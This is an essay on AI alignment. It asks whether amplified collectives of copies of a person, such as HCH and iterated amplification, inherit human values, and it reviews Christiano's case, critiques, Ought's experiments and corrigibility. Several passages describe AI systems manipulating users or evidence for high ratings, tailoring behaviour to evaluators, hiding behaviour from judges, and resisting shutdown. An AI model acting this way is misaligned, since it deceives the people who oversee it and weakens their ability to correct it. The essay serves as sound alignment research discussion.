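# Do amplified human collectives inherit human values or develop misaligned goals of their own?

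## What amplification is and what it would mean to inherit values

In AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want, *amplification* means making a more capable system by letting a person, or a model of a person, delegate parts of a task to many assistants or copies. Paul Christiano developed the best-known version in blog posts from about 2016 and then at OpenAI. He wanted a machine that could outperform any human and still act on a human's values. The system is supposed to get its ability from the number and organization of its members, and its values from the members themselves, who are people or imitations of people. The proposal therefore assumes that a collective keeps its members' values. A collective here is any group of people, imitations or AI models whose joint output somebody treats as one answer or action.

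### Why build a powerful system out of people

Machine learning needs a training signal, a measure of how well the system is doing. A program can compute this signal for a game of Go, and people can supply it for driving a car or labeling photographs by demonstrating the task or grading attempts. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described a further class of tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. No one can do these tasks alone or take in enough information to judge how well a machine is doing them. Waiting for results is possible but slow, since a city comparing transit designs would get its next data point in ten years.

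Christiano gave a more everyday example in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP. Suppose an AI writes his emails. He could grade each draft, wait for the reply and grade the whole exchange, or look back after three years and ask whether the AI had helped him build a lasting friendship. Waiting longer makes it easier for him to see whether things went well, but it also gives the AI more opportunity to manipulate the evidence he sees. If the AI were drafting an infrastructure bill instead, he could hardly tell in advance which of two drafts was better.

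The usual shortcut is a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to match what people want. Christiano and his co-authors used the example of user satisfaction. A system that maximizes reported satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. In November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano described a similar problem in existing systems. He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also said that systems already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

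Imitation looks safer. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano described a "copycat", an AI that predicts what its user would do and does that. Such a system won't plan to take over the world unless its user would. But Christiano also argued that a good part of this guarantee is lost when the imitation is imperfect. Suppose a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95 percent of the time, while a robot needs ten seconds but can fail exactly as the person fails. By many measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, even though its owner wants a slow success, which the person never produces. The safety of an imperfect copycat therefore depends on how its behavior differs from its user's. Researchers still dispute how much danger remains. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examined six arguments that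 a very advanced imitator of humans could threaten extinction, and rejected all six.

Even a perfect imitator is no wiser than the person it copies. Amplification is an attempt to get past this limit by imitating a person who has help.

### HCH, three levels deep

The ideal version is called HCH, a recursive name that stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano (posting as paulfchristiano, 2018) imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult a copy of himself, and so on. If H(Q, f) is the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he can put further questions to f, then HCH is a function f such that f(Q) = H(Q, f) for every question Q.

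Suppose the question is which of two designs for a public transit system is better. Christiano and colleagues broke this question down in their paper, and the example here uses their subquestions with made-up answers.

The Hugh at the top sees the question and both designs. He can't answer it alone in the time he has, so he asks one copy of himself to compare the designs' usefulness, another to compare their total cost, and a third to search for risks.

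On the second level, the copy with the cost question sees that question and any material that came with it, but not what the other two copies are doing. He asks four more copies about construction costs, maintenance, non-financial drawbacks such as disruption, and how to weigh costs now against costs decades away.

On the third level, the copy with the construction question looks up comparable projects and concludes, without needing more help, that design A will cost about 30 percent more to build, mostly because of a tunnel. The third-level copy with the question about distant costs decides that a dollar in forty years should count for nearly as much as a dollar today.

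The copies then pass their answers up. The second-level copy combines the four he receives and reports that A costs about 10 percent more over its lifetime. The top Hugh reads that line alongside one on usefulness and one on risks, and picks a design. He has never heard of the tunnel or seen the ruling on future costs, a value judgment that may well have decided whether the figure was 10 percent or 25. The third-level copies need never learn what the city chose.

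The tree ends only if the questions get smaller. In the discussion under Christiano's post, a reader called Vaniver pointed out that if each Hugh passes on his question unchanged, the tree never ends and nobody does any work, whereas if each Hugh answers what he can and splits up the rest, the tree finishes. The equation for f has one solution if every chain of subquestions ends, but it may have several if questions can lead back to one another. Another reader suggested that one of these could be a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition in such cases and thought that somebody would have to rule out the bad solutions.

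A tree with ten levels, in which each copy of Hugh gets ten queries and one day to think, contains about 1.1 billion copies and some three million years of thought. When asked about a tree of this size, Christiano guessed that it could do something roughly like going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if messages could carry pointers to other material. He added that most people aren't so optimistic.

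### Iterated amplification and distillation

Nobody can run a billion copies of Hugh. Iterated distillation and amplification is a training procedure meant to approximate the result without ever building the tree. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarizing Christiano's scheme, explains it with a personal assistant, where H is the human and A[n] is the model after n rounds:

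1. H trains a first model, A[0], to do an assistant's work as H would do it. The post assumes that A[0] comes close to human ability. It has no skills H lacks, but it is fast, and H can run many copies.
2. H now does the job with help. One copy of A[0] finds a time for the weekly meeting, another sorts out lunch, another balances the client's budget, and H combines the results. The whole team is Amplify(H, A[0]). It is slower and costlier than A[0], and makes better decisions.
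3. H trains a new model, A[1], to reproduce quickly what the team produces slowly. This step is distillation.
4. H teams up with copies of A[1], and the output of that team trains A[2].

In general, A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n])). H stays the same person, and only the assistants change. One commenter on the post worked out that in the smallest case, where A[0] is a rock and H always has two assistants, A[n] imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 humans, or 1,023 after ten rounds.

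AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned in a similar loop. A slow search through possible moves improved on the program's initial choices, and the program then trained to match the search's results. But the rules of Go determine who wins, whereas nothing outside the amplification process defines a good answer. That standard comes entirely from how H splits questions and combines the replies, and Christiano and his colleagues hoped that the model would learn H's value judgments along with H's skills.

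Their paper reported tests on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. The method learned almost as fast as ordinary training on correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break a problem down, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. However, a hand-written algorithm stood in for the human, and the paper states that the results do not show whether people can break down interesting real tasks. The results could not show anything about values either, since the shortest path does not depend on anyone's values. OpenAI's public announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), described the idea as in its very early stages.

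The finished model does not contain the decomposition tree, and it may reach its answers by a quite different route from the one H and the assistants took. Values could therefore be lost during either distillation or amplification, and the guest post lists a requirement for each. Distillation must produce a model that behaves as its overseer would, and amplification must not introduce any misaligned optimization when many aligned assistants work together. (A third requirement is that at least some people must be able to keep improving their abilities by delegating.) Whether collectives inherit values depends on the amplification requirement, and would remain an open question even if distillation worked perfectly.

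### Imitation and approval

"Training A[n+1] on the team's output" can mean training it to say what the team would say or to say whatever the team would rate most highly. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, worked out where each leads if training goes on forever and succeeds completely. Imitation leads to HCH, a tree with only humans in it. Approval leads to a tree in which humans alternate with models, and each model tries to maximize the approval of a human who relies on an older model of the same kind. These models might come up with ideas that no human would have had. They might also come up with bad ideas that sound excellent, and if their flaws take years to show, the system will look better than it is until then.

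If an approval tree pursues a strange goal, that goal may have come from the models, so the case is weak evidence about whether groups of people keep people's values. The imitation tree is the cleaner test because every member is Hugh. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Hubinger noted that approval training can lead back to HCH if the human scores each answer by its distance from what he would have said before seeing it. Christiano found pure imitation inadequate in the block-stacking case and thought that falling back on maximization was a sensible response. His recent worries are about maximization. According to the summary by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he expects that better graders, and fixes for tricks that earn a high score without doing the job, will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping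 a superintelligence under control.

### What "inheriting values" means

A collective inherits its members' values if its output serves ends that the members would endorse if they understood that output and its effects.

The definition includes "if" because nobody in a large tree understands the output and its effects. The top Hugh has only a three-line summary, so asking him whether he approves of the transit decision tells you whether he likes the summary. The definition refers instead to what he would think after seeing the tunnel, the ruling on future costs, and the city twenty years later.

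Inheriting values is close to what Christiano, in a conversation with Filan, called intent alignment, which means that an AI is trying to do what its user wants. But it's hard to say where in a tree of copies the trying happens, so the definition of inheritance depends on the ends that the output serves.

Even if every copy of Hugh answers his own question honestly and carefully, it doesn't follow that the tree as a whole serves ends Hugh endorses. Philosophers would say that a property composes if a whole has it whenever all its parts do. Being made of copper composes, but being light does not, since enough light bricks make a heavy wall. The hope behind amplification is that serving Hugh's ends also composes.

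Inheriting values is different from giving correct answers. The transit tree might get the tunnel's price wrong by half and still pursue goals Hugh endorses. It might also get every figure right but steer the city toward whichever design will most impress visiting officials, even though Hugh doesn't endorse that goal.

If working in the group changes what its members care about, they may endorse the output because of that change. Christiano made the same point to Filan about whole societies, saying that people who have gone down a bad path are "by construction now happy" with where they are. The test must therefore be whether the members would have endorsed the output before they joined. Some changes of mind will pass that test, because the earlier person would have welcomed them if shown the reasons.

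### Error, drift and emergent goals

A collective can go wrong in different ways that call for different responses. Suppose a hospital is managed by a hierarchy of copies of one conscientious doctor, Dr. Lind. The top copy decides how to run the hospital, copies below her manage the pharmacy, admissions, discharge and the budget, and copies below them handle individual cases. Each department keeps a handbook, which its copies read and amend. One day the hospital sends home a man who should have stayed, and he dies.

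Perhaps a copy in the pharmacy misread a table for patients with weak kidneys, the copy handling the man's case relied on her, and his test results looked better than they were. That is *collective error*, a bad output from a group that is not consistently pursuing some other goal. The error may be serious, and it may recur because every copy shares Dr. Lind's blind spots. But if the copies learn what happened, they will want to fix it, and nothing in the hospital works against the fix.

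Or perhaps the discharge handbook has changed. Dr. Lind used to think a discharge was good if the patient could manage at home. But bed shortages kept coming up in the questions her copies received, and one copy after another added a line to the handbook about freeing beds. New copies now read a handbook in which a good discharge is a fast one. This is *value drift*, a change in what the members, or the whole, treat as good, caused by the way the group works. Facts alone won't correct it, because the copies can read the man's file and still defend a decision that would have appalled Dr. Lind two years ago.

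In the third possibility, every copy still cares about patients, but the hospital keeps its recorded death rate low by whatever means are open. It sends dying patients home. When the regulator forbids that, admissions starts turning away the riskiest cases, and when the regulator stops that too, deaths begin to appear in the records under other departments. No copy decided on any such policy, and each answered a narrow question in a defensible way. An *emergent goal* is an end that a collective pursues across varied circumstances although its members did not choose it. The sign of one here is that the hospital finds another way to keep its recorded death rate low each time the regulator blocks the last.

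The man's death fits all three stories, and ten more like it would too. To tell the stories apart, one has to change something (give the copies the facts, bring in someone who has not read the handbook, or close off a route) and watch what the hospital does next. The stories can also combine, since a handbook that has drifted far enough could help lead a hospital to chase a lower death rate.

Christiano did not claim to know that a tree of copies would avoid all this. He called HCH his best way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment", but also said it had plenty of problems. He thought it was unclear whether the versions someone could actually build would continue to reflect the human's judgment. He also saw a tension with ability, because a more guarded human makes the system weaker but more likely to reflect the human's interests. If Dr. Lind insisted on going through every discharge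 herself, she would notice what had happened to the handbook, but she could run only one ward.

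## The argument that a system of aligned people stays aligned

Christiano made his case for amplification in posts and exchanges with critics, without listing its premises. Reconstructed for Hugh and his copies, the argument is as follows.

1. Hugh is well-meaning.
2. The copies are faithful, so each one answers as Hugh would, even when the question is a strange one.
3. Combining the copies makes the system more capable without adding any optimization towards ends that Hugh doesn't share.
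4. The members understand enough of what they are doing for their values to bear on the result.
5. Each round of amplification and distillation preserves what the last round had.

If all of this is true, the system keeps serving goals that Hugh would endorse, no matter how many rounds it goes through. *Optimization* here means that a person or program searches through many possibilities and keeps those that score best by some measure.

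The argument has the form of a mathematical induction. Christiano has described alignment as an "inductive invariant", a property that holds at the start and that every later step preserves. The disputes are mostly about facts, because every premise is at least partly empirical. Whether Hugh is well-meaning depends on what he is like and on what counts as good. Whether the copies are faithful is a question about machine learning. Giving people fragments of a large task would show whether they understand them. Whether combining people adds new optimization depends on how they work together, which is harder to observe. Preservation would follow from the other premises if a round lost nothing at all, but any real round will lose something, so preservation depends on whether the losses accumulate.

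The list does not include the claim that a system is aligned whenever its parts are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and probably the best-known critic of amplification, thought the case needed some narrower assumption, which he hadn't seen. His objections appear in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Christiano agreed with him on this point, saying that his argument had never been that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned".

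### A trustworthy person, faithfully copied

Yudkowsky granted that a suitable Hugh exists. He named Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman as people to whom he would hand "the keys to the universe", expecting to get them back. One commenter thought this assumption was dangerous, because once people know that a reputation for good values leads to such power, some will try to acquire one. Another commenter pointed out that a copy near the top of a tree commands an enormous amount of labor, so if the copies have even a slight wish for personal happiness, they might start trading favors.

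The two men differed more over faithful copying, though less than one might expect. Yudkowsky argued that it is harder to imitate someone exactly than to outperform them. For example, it would be harder to build a Go program whose play scholars can't distinguish from that of the Japanese master Shusaku than to build one that beats him. An AI that could imitate a person exactly would therefore already be very powerful, and somebody would have to make it safe first.

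Yudkowsky would have been fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that was five IQ points duller but otherwise just like him. He was less comfortable with a copy that merely convinces human judges, because it could hide anything the judges can't detect. He compared this to asking an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to check that the program solves the cube, but much harder to check that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to transmit a phone signal.

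Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't counting on it. He wanted a smarter overseer to examine the weaker system's reasoning, and methods for finding the situations in which a system was most likely to behave badly. He wrote that if someone persuaded him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed. These difficulties come from distillation, so a tree that contained only the real Hugh would not have them. The remaining premises are about what happens when perfect copies are combined.

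### Adding capability without adding optimization

Christiano argues that misalignment results from specific optimization pressures. "Unalignment isn't a thing that magically happens", he told Yudkowsky. A system doesn't start pursuing a bad end just because it is large, or because nobody in it can see the whole. Some process has to search through the possibilities and keep the ones that serve that end. If there is no such process inside a single copy of Hugh, and the way of combining copies doesn't introduce one, the tree may still make many mistakes, but nothing will push them all in the same direction, so the tree won't develop goals of its own.

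Christiano's plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability but no harmful optimization, and repeat. A commenter accused him of willful blindness, since even ordinary employees have interests that conflict with their employers'. Christiano replied that he had stated a goal, not claimed to have reached it. He also thought employees were a poor comparison, because evolution has shaped them to look after themselves. He then listed ways harmful optimization might get into a tree of people. To keep up with competitors, the members might deliberately search for better results, using methods they can't align. Ideas that are good at spreading might crowd out others. Or a member might, in some unusual situation, start scheming towards its own goal. He thought there were plausible approaches to all of these problems, but wrote that he was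 struggling with them.

The no-new-optimization premise began as a design requirement, but stating a requirement doesn't show that anyone can meet it. Hubinger gave a reason to think a tree of people might meet it. In a post favoring imitation over approval, he pointed out that perfect imitation leads to HCH, which is "just a bunch of humans". He thought there was a strong case that the group is aligned if someone can instruct those humans not to do things like run arbitrary Turing machines.

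A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, and with the right rules it can carry out any computation that any computer can. A person with a rulebook, a pencil and enough paper can do the same by hand, and so can a tree of people. Hubinger needed the exception because, without the ban, a group of kind people could be working through the steps of a hostile AI, and we couldn't tell what they were computing from the fact that they were all human. He made the argument in a sentence and set the full question aside as complicated. He claimed only that HCH would be trying to do what people want, and accepted that it would have "benign failures".

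In the comments on Hubinger's post, one reader observed that human society is also made up of humans, and often does things that no single intelligent person would decide to do. Another asked what HCH could still do under the ban. If the members exchange only short messages, perhaps they can do difficult things only by running programs they don't understand. Hubinger answered that this would make HCH uncompetitive, not misaligned. The reader replied that alignment then becomes trivial, because one could instruct the humans to answer only simple arithmetic questions. Hubinger called this a good point and restated his claim to say that real people with careful instructions would be more likely to form a tree that is too weak than one that is misaligned.

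I find the restated claim believable, but it is a good deal weaker than the original.

The argument is a forecast about how careful people would behave, and no one had tested it. William Saunders, a researcher who worked on some of the experiments described below, added that the list of banned activities would have to include others, such as searching through every possible string of text for the one that wins the most approval. He expected that writing such rules while leaving the system highly capable could take a lot of further alignment work. He also worried that an imitation tree might be unable to solve many problems without this kind of search.

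Researchers had proposed short messages as a security measure, because a long text has more room for a misleading argument or a threat that corrupts its reader, who might then pass it on. But people who read only short messages understand less of what the system is doing. Shortening messages to keep out harmful optimization therefore makes it harder for the members' values to influence the result. Hubinger preferred longer messages and doubted that a tree limited to short ones could do very much.

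According to Vaniver (2019) in *The View from 2018*, Christiano hopes that small pieces can be honest and use few resources. A piece is honest in this sense if it works only on the question it received and sends its messages in plain English that an operator can read. This hope is easy to mistake for the claim that aligned pieces make an aligned whole, and some careful readers did so, including Vaniver, who admitted to having made the mistake a year earlier.

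Vaniver still saw a gap, because honest pieces can jointly carry out a search, including a search for better ways of searching, and the result might be an optimizer that no single piece contains. When a commenter asked how this could begin unless somebody in the hierarchy started it, Vaniver agreed that somebody would. In Hugh's tree, the top Hugh might start it by asking his copies to find a better way of comparing transit designs. His request would be entirely well-meant, but he might not be able to assess what the search produces.

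### Good people operating a machine

Yudkowsky's main objection concerns what the people in the system understand. Christiano had once described to him a system of people who each work for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, while nobody has any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. His replies are so good that people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle used the story to argue that following a program isn't the same as understanding. Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from it, which is that even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the man doesn't, so he can't express his own taste when the room orders from a restaurant.

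Yudkowsky argued that the same goes for morality. If good people operate the parts of a Turing machine and none of them has an overall view, their goodness does not make the machine good. Allowing them to break the rules when they have moral objections would not help, because a person about to write a 1 in a square can't see what the 1 is for.

To make the problem concrete, he chose Hessian-free optimization, a mathematical technique for training neural networks, because it has no everyday metaphor, whereas a second derivative can at least be explained in terms of acceleration. He imagined copies of someone who knows only arithmetic and is bright enough to learn algebra in a day, but whose time then runs out. He asked how any number of them could invent the technique unless they were blindly running a program that did the understanding for them, and why such a program would have their values.

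The example refutes the claim that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. It doesn't show that people who can't see the whole will serve harmful goals, since the same operators might be doing long division. What the machine does depends on which program it runs and how that program got there. The members' understanding and the absence of harmful optimization therefore play different roles in Christiano's argument. If nothing in the tree has searched for a program with harmful goals, there may be nothing for the members to catch, but if something has, they can stop it only if they understand what they are looking at.

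In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that amplification fails if they do. He thought they still disagreed about "the decomposability of cognitive work", meaning whether people can break every important task into pieces that somebody can do with understanding. If they can, members of the collective never have to run a program they don't understand. He thought the way to settle the matter was to find simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results, and run the experiment.

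Yudkowsky accepted that exact imitation would avoid the usual dangers of training an AI on rewards, and that "a civilization of Pauls could do nice things" if its members lived long enough. Christiano accepted that all the difficulties Yudkowsky raised were legitimate, and that the scheme would be almost hopeless if it made AI even ten times slower. Yudkowsky still concluded that nobody could get an aligned powerful AI this way without already having an aligned superintelligence, and Christiano still thought his approach more promising than the alternatives he knew of.

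In the comments, the dispute narrowed to how long each person gets to think. One reader feared that people with too little time would become "human transistors", switching symbols in a computation that none of them understood. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, really couldn't match a single scientist working for a year. The reader thought they probably could, because someone with a week can spend a day or two catching up on what others have learned and still have time to add to it. But the reader doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, except by becoming transistors. The reader was guessing and thought the exact threshold might move.

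Christiano also admitted that some abilities are hard to split up. A skill built up through long practice may be available only when the person who has it looks at the problem, in which case amplification has to learn the skill from scratch. A tree could replace flashes of insight with brute force, by generating a vast number of candidate ideas and checking each one. But this is powerful optimization, and it may select a candidate that fools the checkers. Christiano hoped that people could split up the checking, and so make it secure, even where they couldn't split up the inventing. One commenter felt that this only passed the alignment problem to whoever designs the method for combining the pieces.

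The premise about understanding thus supports the premise about optimization. When people can't split a task into pieces they understand, they will be tempted to search for an answer instead, and that search could introduce goals that nobody chose.

### Ought's experiments

Ought, a nonprofit research organization with Christiano on its board, tried to find out how far people can split thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. It calls thinking divided this way *factored cognition*. In *Factored Cognition*, Ought describes a tree like Hugh's, in which everyone has 15 minutes and up to 100 fast copies to help, and asks which tasks would still be out of reach.

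Ought ran its relay experiment from September to November 2018, with 103 volunteer programmers working on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both mathematical insight and working code. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with the notes and code left by earlier players, then handed over to someone new to the problem.

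The players started 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The players spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, so a lack of time probably doesn't fully explain the failures, although some problems got far more attention than others and only 25 had chains of more than five people. The longest chain, of 41 players, failed to solve its problem, and a mistake in one line of the code was still there when the last player finished. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, did not rigorously compare the results with those of people working alone, and he thought experienced teams might do better.

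One participant recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which didn't require understanding the full problem. This is mildly encouraging about ability but rather troubling about values, because the work went best under the same condition that worried Yudkowsky, where the person doing it doesn't need to know what it is for.

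In its second experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether judges who each saw one step of an argument could jointly tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a movie review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that the expert considered either at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim with a tree of subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. One judge might see the main claim with its subclaims, and another might see a single subclaim with its quotations, but no judge was supposed to know the rest. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

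The analysis covered 49 arguments (24 for true claims and 25 for false ones) and 2,722 judgments. Each step had at least four judges. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so it looked for the settings with the highest recall (the share of true claims that the group accepted) that kept precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80 percent.

| What the judges had to go on | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
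|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotations | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, divided among judges | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Without any evidence, the judges performed at chance. With the divided arguments they did better, accepting only one of the 25 false claims, though they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. This improvement is fragile because judges disagreed widely about the same step and Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. The best result for divided arguments came from giving nearly all the weight to the most skeptical judge of each step. With a more ordinary setting, the group accepted nine false claims. The results also don't show that deeper arguments did better than shallow ones, so we can't conclude from them whether adding levels helps.

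Some of the mistakes came from the division itself. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and in the supporting quotations the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was too scattered for the second expert to fit into a short quotation. In other cases, a reviewer conveyed an opinion over several paragraphs without stating it in any single sentence.

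Both experiments bear on whether people can do good work when a task is split into pieces, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a group keeps its members' values. Everyone in the relay wanted the correct number, and Project Euler's website could check it automatically. For the movie reviews, an expert had decided the right verdict in advance. The movie experiment came a little closer to testing values, because 25 of the arguments supported something false and the judges had to avoid being misled. But a group's ability to resist someone else's bad argument doesn't show whether it would develop bad goals of its own.

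In 2018, Christiano predicted that good demonstrations of people splitting up hard tasks would arrive within one or two years. When a reader asked two years later, he said he was happy with the progress overall, but that it was much slower than he had hoped. The latest projects on Ought's list, from September 2022, are a software library and a tutorial for writing programs that combine calls to language models.

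### Corrigibility in place of exact values

Even if a single round works well, the argument needs the losses to stay small over many rounds, and amplification has nothing like the rules of Go to measure them against. Yudkowsky pointed out that a Go program trained only to match the results of its own longer searches, and never on who won, might stop improving with no way to detect it. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting Hugh think for an arbitrarily long time, but he believed that people who did so would eventually reach good enough answers. Vaniver was less sure, especially about when a system adopts a new style of thinking. Its predecessors may no longer understand it well enough to oversee it, and if it oversees itself, it uses the same reasoning that may have gone wrong.

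Christiano's answer was to aim for *corrigibility*, which he expected to be easier to preserve than a full set of values. A corrigible agent is willing to be corrected or shut down by those in charge, and to keep them informed. An ordinary agent wants any successor it builds to share its own preferences. If those preferences are a distorted version of Hugh's, the distortion will persist or grow, as Christiano argued in a passage that *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes. A corrigible agent may have only a rough idea of what Hugh wants, but it knows he would like that idea to become more accurate, so it helps to improve it. Christiano compared the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a misstep to either side tends to bring you back to the middle. Others call this a *basin of attraction*.

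Correcting part of the distortion in each round would keep the total bounded. Let *e*ₙ be the distortion after *n* rounds, and suppose each round adds an amount *d*. Without correction, *e*ₙ = *nd*, which grows without limit. If each round carries over only a fraction *c* of the earlier distortion, then *e*ₙ₊₁ = *ce*ₙ + *d*, and the total levels off at *d*/(1 − *c*). With *d* = 1 and *c* = ½, the distortion never exceeds 2, whereas without correction it would reach 100 after a hundred rounds. Christiano's argument is a reason to expect that *c* is below 1, but it doesn't include an estimate of *c*, and it applies only to systems that are corrigible enough to start with.

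In Hugh's tree, a corrigible copy would only need to recognize that weighing costs forty years away is a value judgment, and pass the question up the tree instead of quietly settling it. He wouldn't need to know exactly how the city should weigh them. Christiano thought training an AI to be corrigible was more like breeding an animal to be docile than breeding it to care about some complicated goal. He saw a reasonable chance that people could already use basic techniques to breed docile creatures of superhuman intelligence. He also expected the overseer in each round to be nearly as capable as the system in training, or more capable if amplification worked, so no one would ever have to control something vastly cleverer than themselves.

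Some formal results support the idea that corrigibility is attainable. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proved that an agent can be exactly corrigible in a single round of the off-switch game, a simple model in which a machine can let a human turn it off or try to prevent it. Another theorem extends the guarantees beyond a single round. The agent has five separate goals in strict order of priority, with deferring to humans and keeping the switch within their reach ranked above doing the task. People's motives aren't ordered this way, so the proof doesn't show that a tree of Hughs would be corrigible. Whether corrigibility carries over from members to a whole is a further question.

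*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues against the idea of the ravine. It compares the designers of advanced AI to a shipbuilder who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Testing soon reveals the leaks, but once the visible faults are fixed, the shipbuilder needs a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Machine learning doesn't yet have such a theory, and training a system against each fault as it appears may only teach it to pass the tests. The essay concludes that this way of developing advanced AI is nearly certain to fail, but acknowledges that anyone who sets out to list hidden flaws may overestimate the risk.

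This argument concerns trained machines and is weaker against a tree of real people, whose reactions we know something about. It still applies to the size of the tree. Researchers can test Hugh with ten assistants, but a Hugh among a billion copies may face questions unlike any a person has had to answer.

Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* argues that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility still requires somebody to work out what humans value, and that this matters more as an AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-lasting. The transit tree shows this difficulty. A copy who wants to keep the top Hugh informed can't pass on everything, so he has to judge which facts Hugh would care about. The copy who looked up construction costs would gladly have mentioned that the extra expense came from a tunnel, if he had known that anyone was choosing between two designs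 for a city.

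## What is lost when work and responsibility are divided

Even if the copy of Hugh who priced the tunnel had known about the two designs, he might have kept quiet, expecting the copy searching for risks to raise the issue. So a group whose members all mean well can still fail to act on their values in two ways. A member who sees only a subtask may be unable to tell whether it serves a good end, and a member who can tell may leave it to someone else to object.

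### Tasks that look harmless in pieces

Stuart Armstrong raised the first problem in a critique of amplification, where he pointed out that most actions aren't good or bad in themselves. Cutting someone open is assault unless you are a surgeon. Killing a pigeon matters little in a city with too many of them, but a great deal if the bird is the last male passenger pigeon. Armstrong called such tasks *ambiguously aligned*, because nobody can tell whether they are good without knowing the context, the trade-offs and the risks. An assistant can safely assume that driving a virtuous person to an important meeting is good, and still not know whether running over a pigeon on the way is acceptable.

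Armstrong considered two ways of telling a subordinate enough, and thought both failed. The first is to give every subordinate the full context. That would remove part of amplification's appeal, which was that only the person at the top had to keep the whole picture in mind while subordinates worked safely on their own small parts. The second is to write instructions that settle every trade-off a subordinate might meet. For anything complicated, he thought this would be as hard as building a fully friendly AI from scratch.

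A middle option is to give a member part of the context and let it ask for more, as Christiano hoped a corrigible copy would. One commenter also thought division had an advantage, because if each piece is small enough for a person to understand, researchers can read through the tree, find the moral questions and examine them with special care. That would help more with questions that look like moral ones, such as how much to count costs forty years away, than with harm that comes from combining pieces when no single piece looks suspicious.

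A charity might use figures on average household income by zip code to decide where to put food banks, while a predatory lender might use them to find people who will struggle to repay. If one request in a hundred for these figures has a harmful purpose, a conscientious member of the collective who sees only the request should answer it unless the harm is about a hundred times as large as the usual benefit. Everyone else who receives a fragment of the lender's plan can reason the same way, so the plan can be carried out without anyone having made a poor judgment.

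Information also gets lost on the way up. Armstrong compared the person at the top to a king with all-seeing ministers. The king can't take in everything they know, so they have to summarize, and a summary can be strictly true and still push him towards a particular decision. A bias shared by all the ministers is enough to cause this, even if they don't conspire.

Armstrong argued more broadly that alignment usually holds only for certain tasks and powers. A spam filter serves its users well as long as it can't influence who sends what. Each round of amplification gives the assistants bigger tasks and more options.

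### If anyone can object, who does?

Now suppose the members can all see the problem. Game theorists model what may happen next with the *volunteer's dilemma*. Each of *n* people can prevent some harm by speaking up. If at least one does, everyone gets a benefit *b*. Speaking up also has a drawback *c* for anyone who does it, smaller than *b*, such as lost time or an awkward conversation. They all decide at once, without talking to one another.

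Someone who is alone will always speak, because the benefit *b* is greater than the burden of speaking, *c*. In a larger group, if everybody follows the same strategy, then in equilibrium each person stays silent with some probability *q*. Speaking is worth *b* − *c*. Staying silent is worth *b* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 people speaks, which has probability 1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹. People will choose at random only if both options are worth the same, so *b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹), which means that *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. The chance that everyone stays silent is *q*ⁿ, or *c*/*b* raised to the power *n*/(*n* − 1). If *c* is a tenth of *b*, the numbers are as follows.

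| People in the group | Chance that a given person speaks | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
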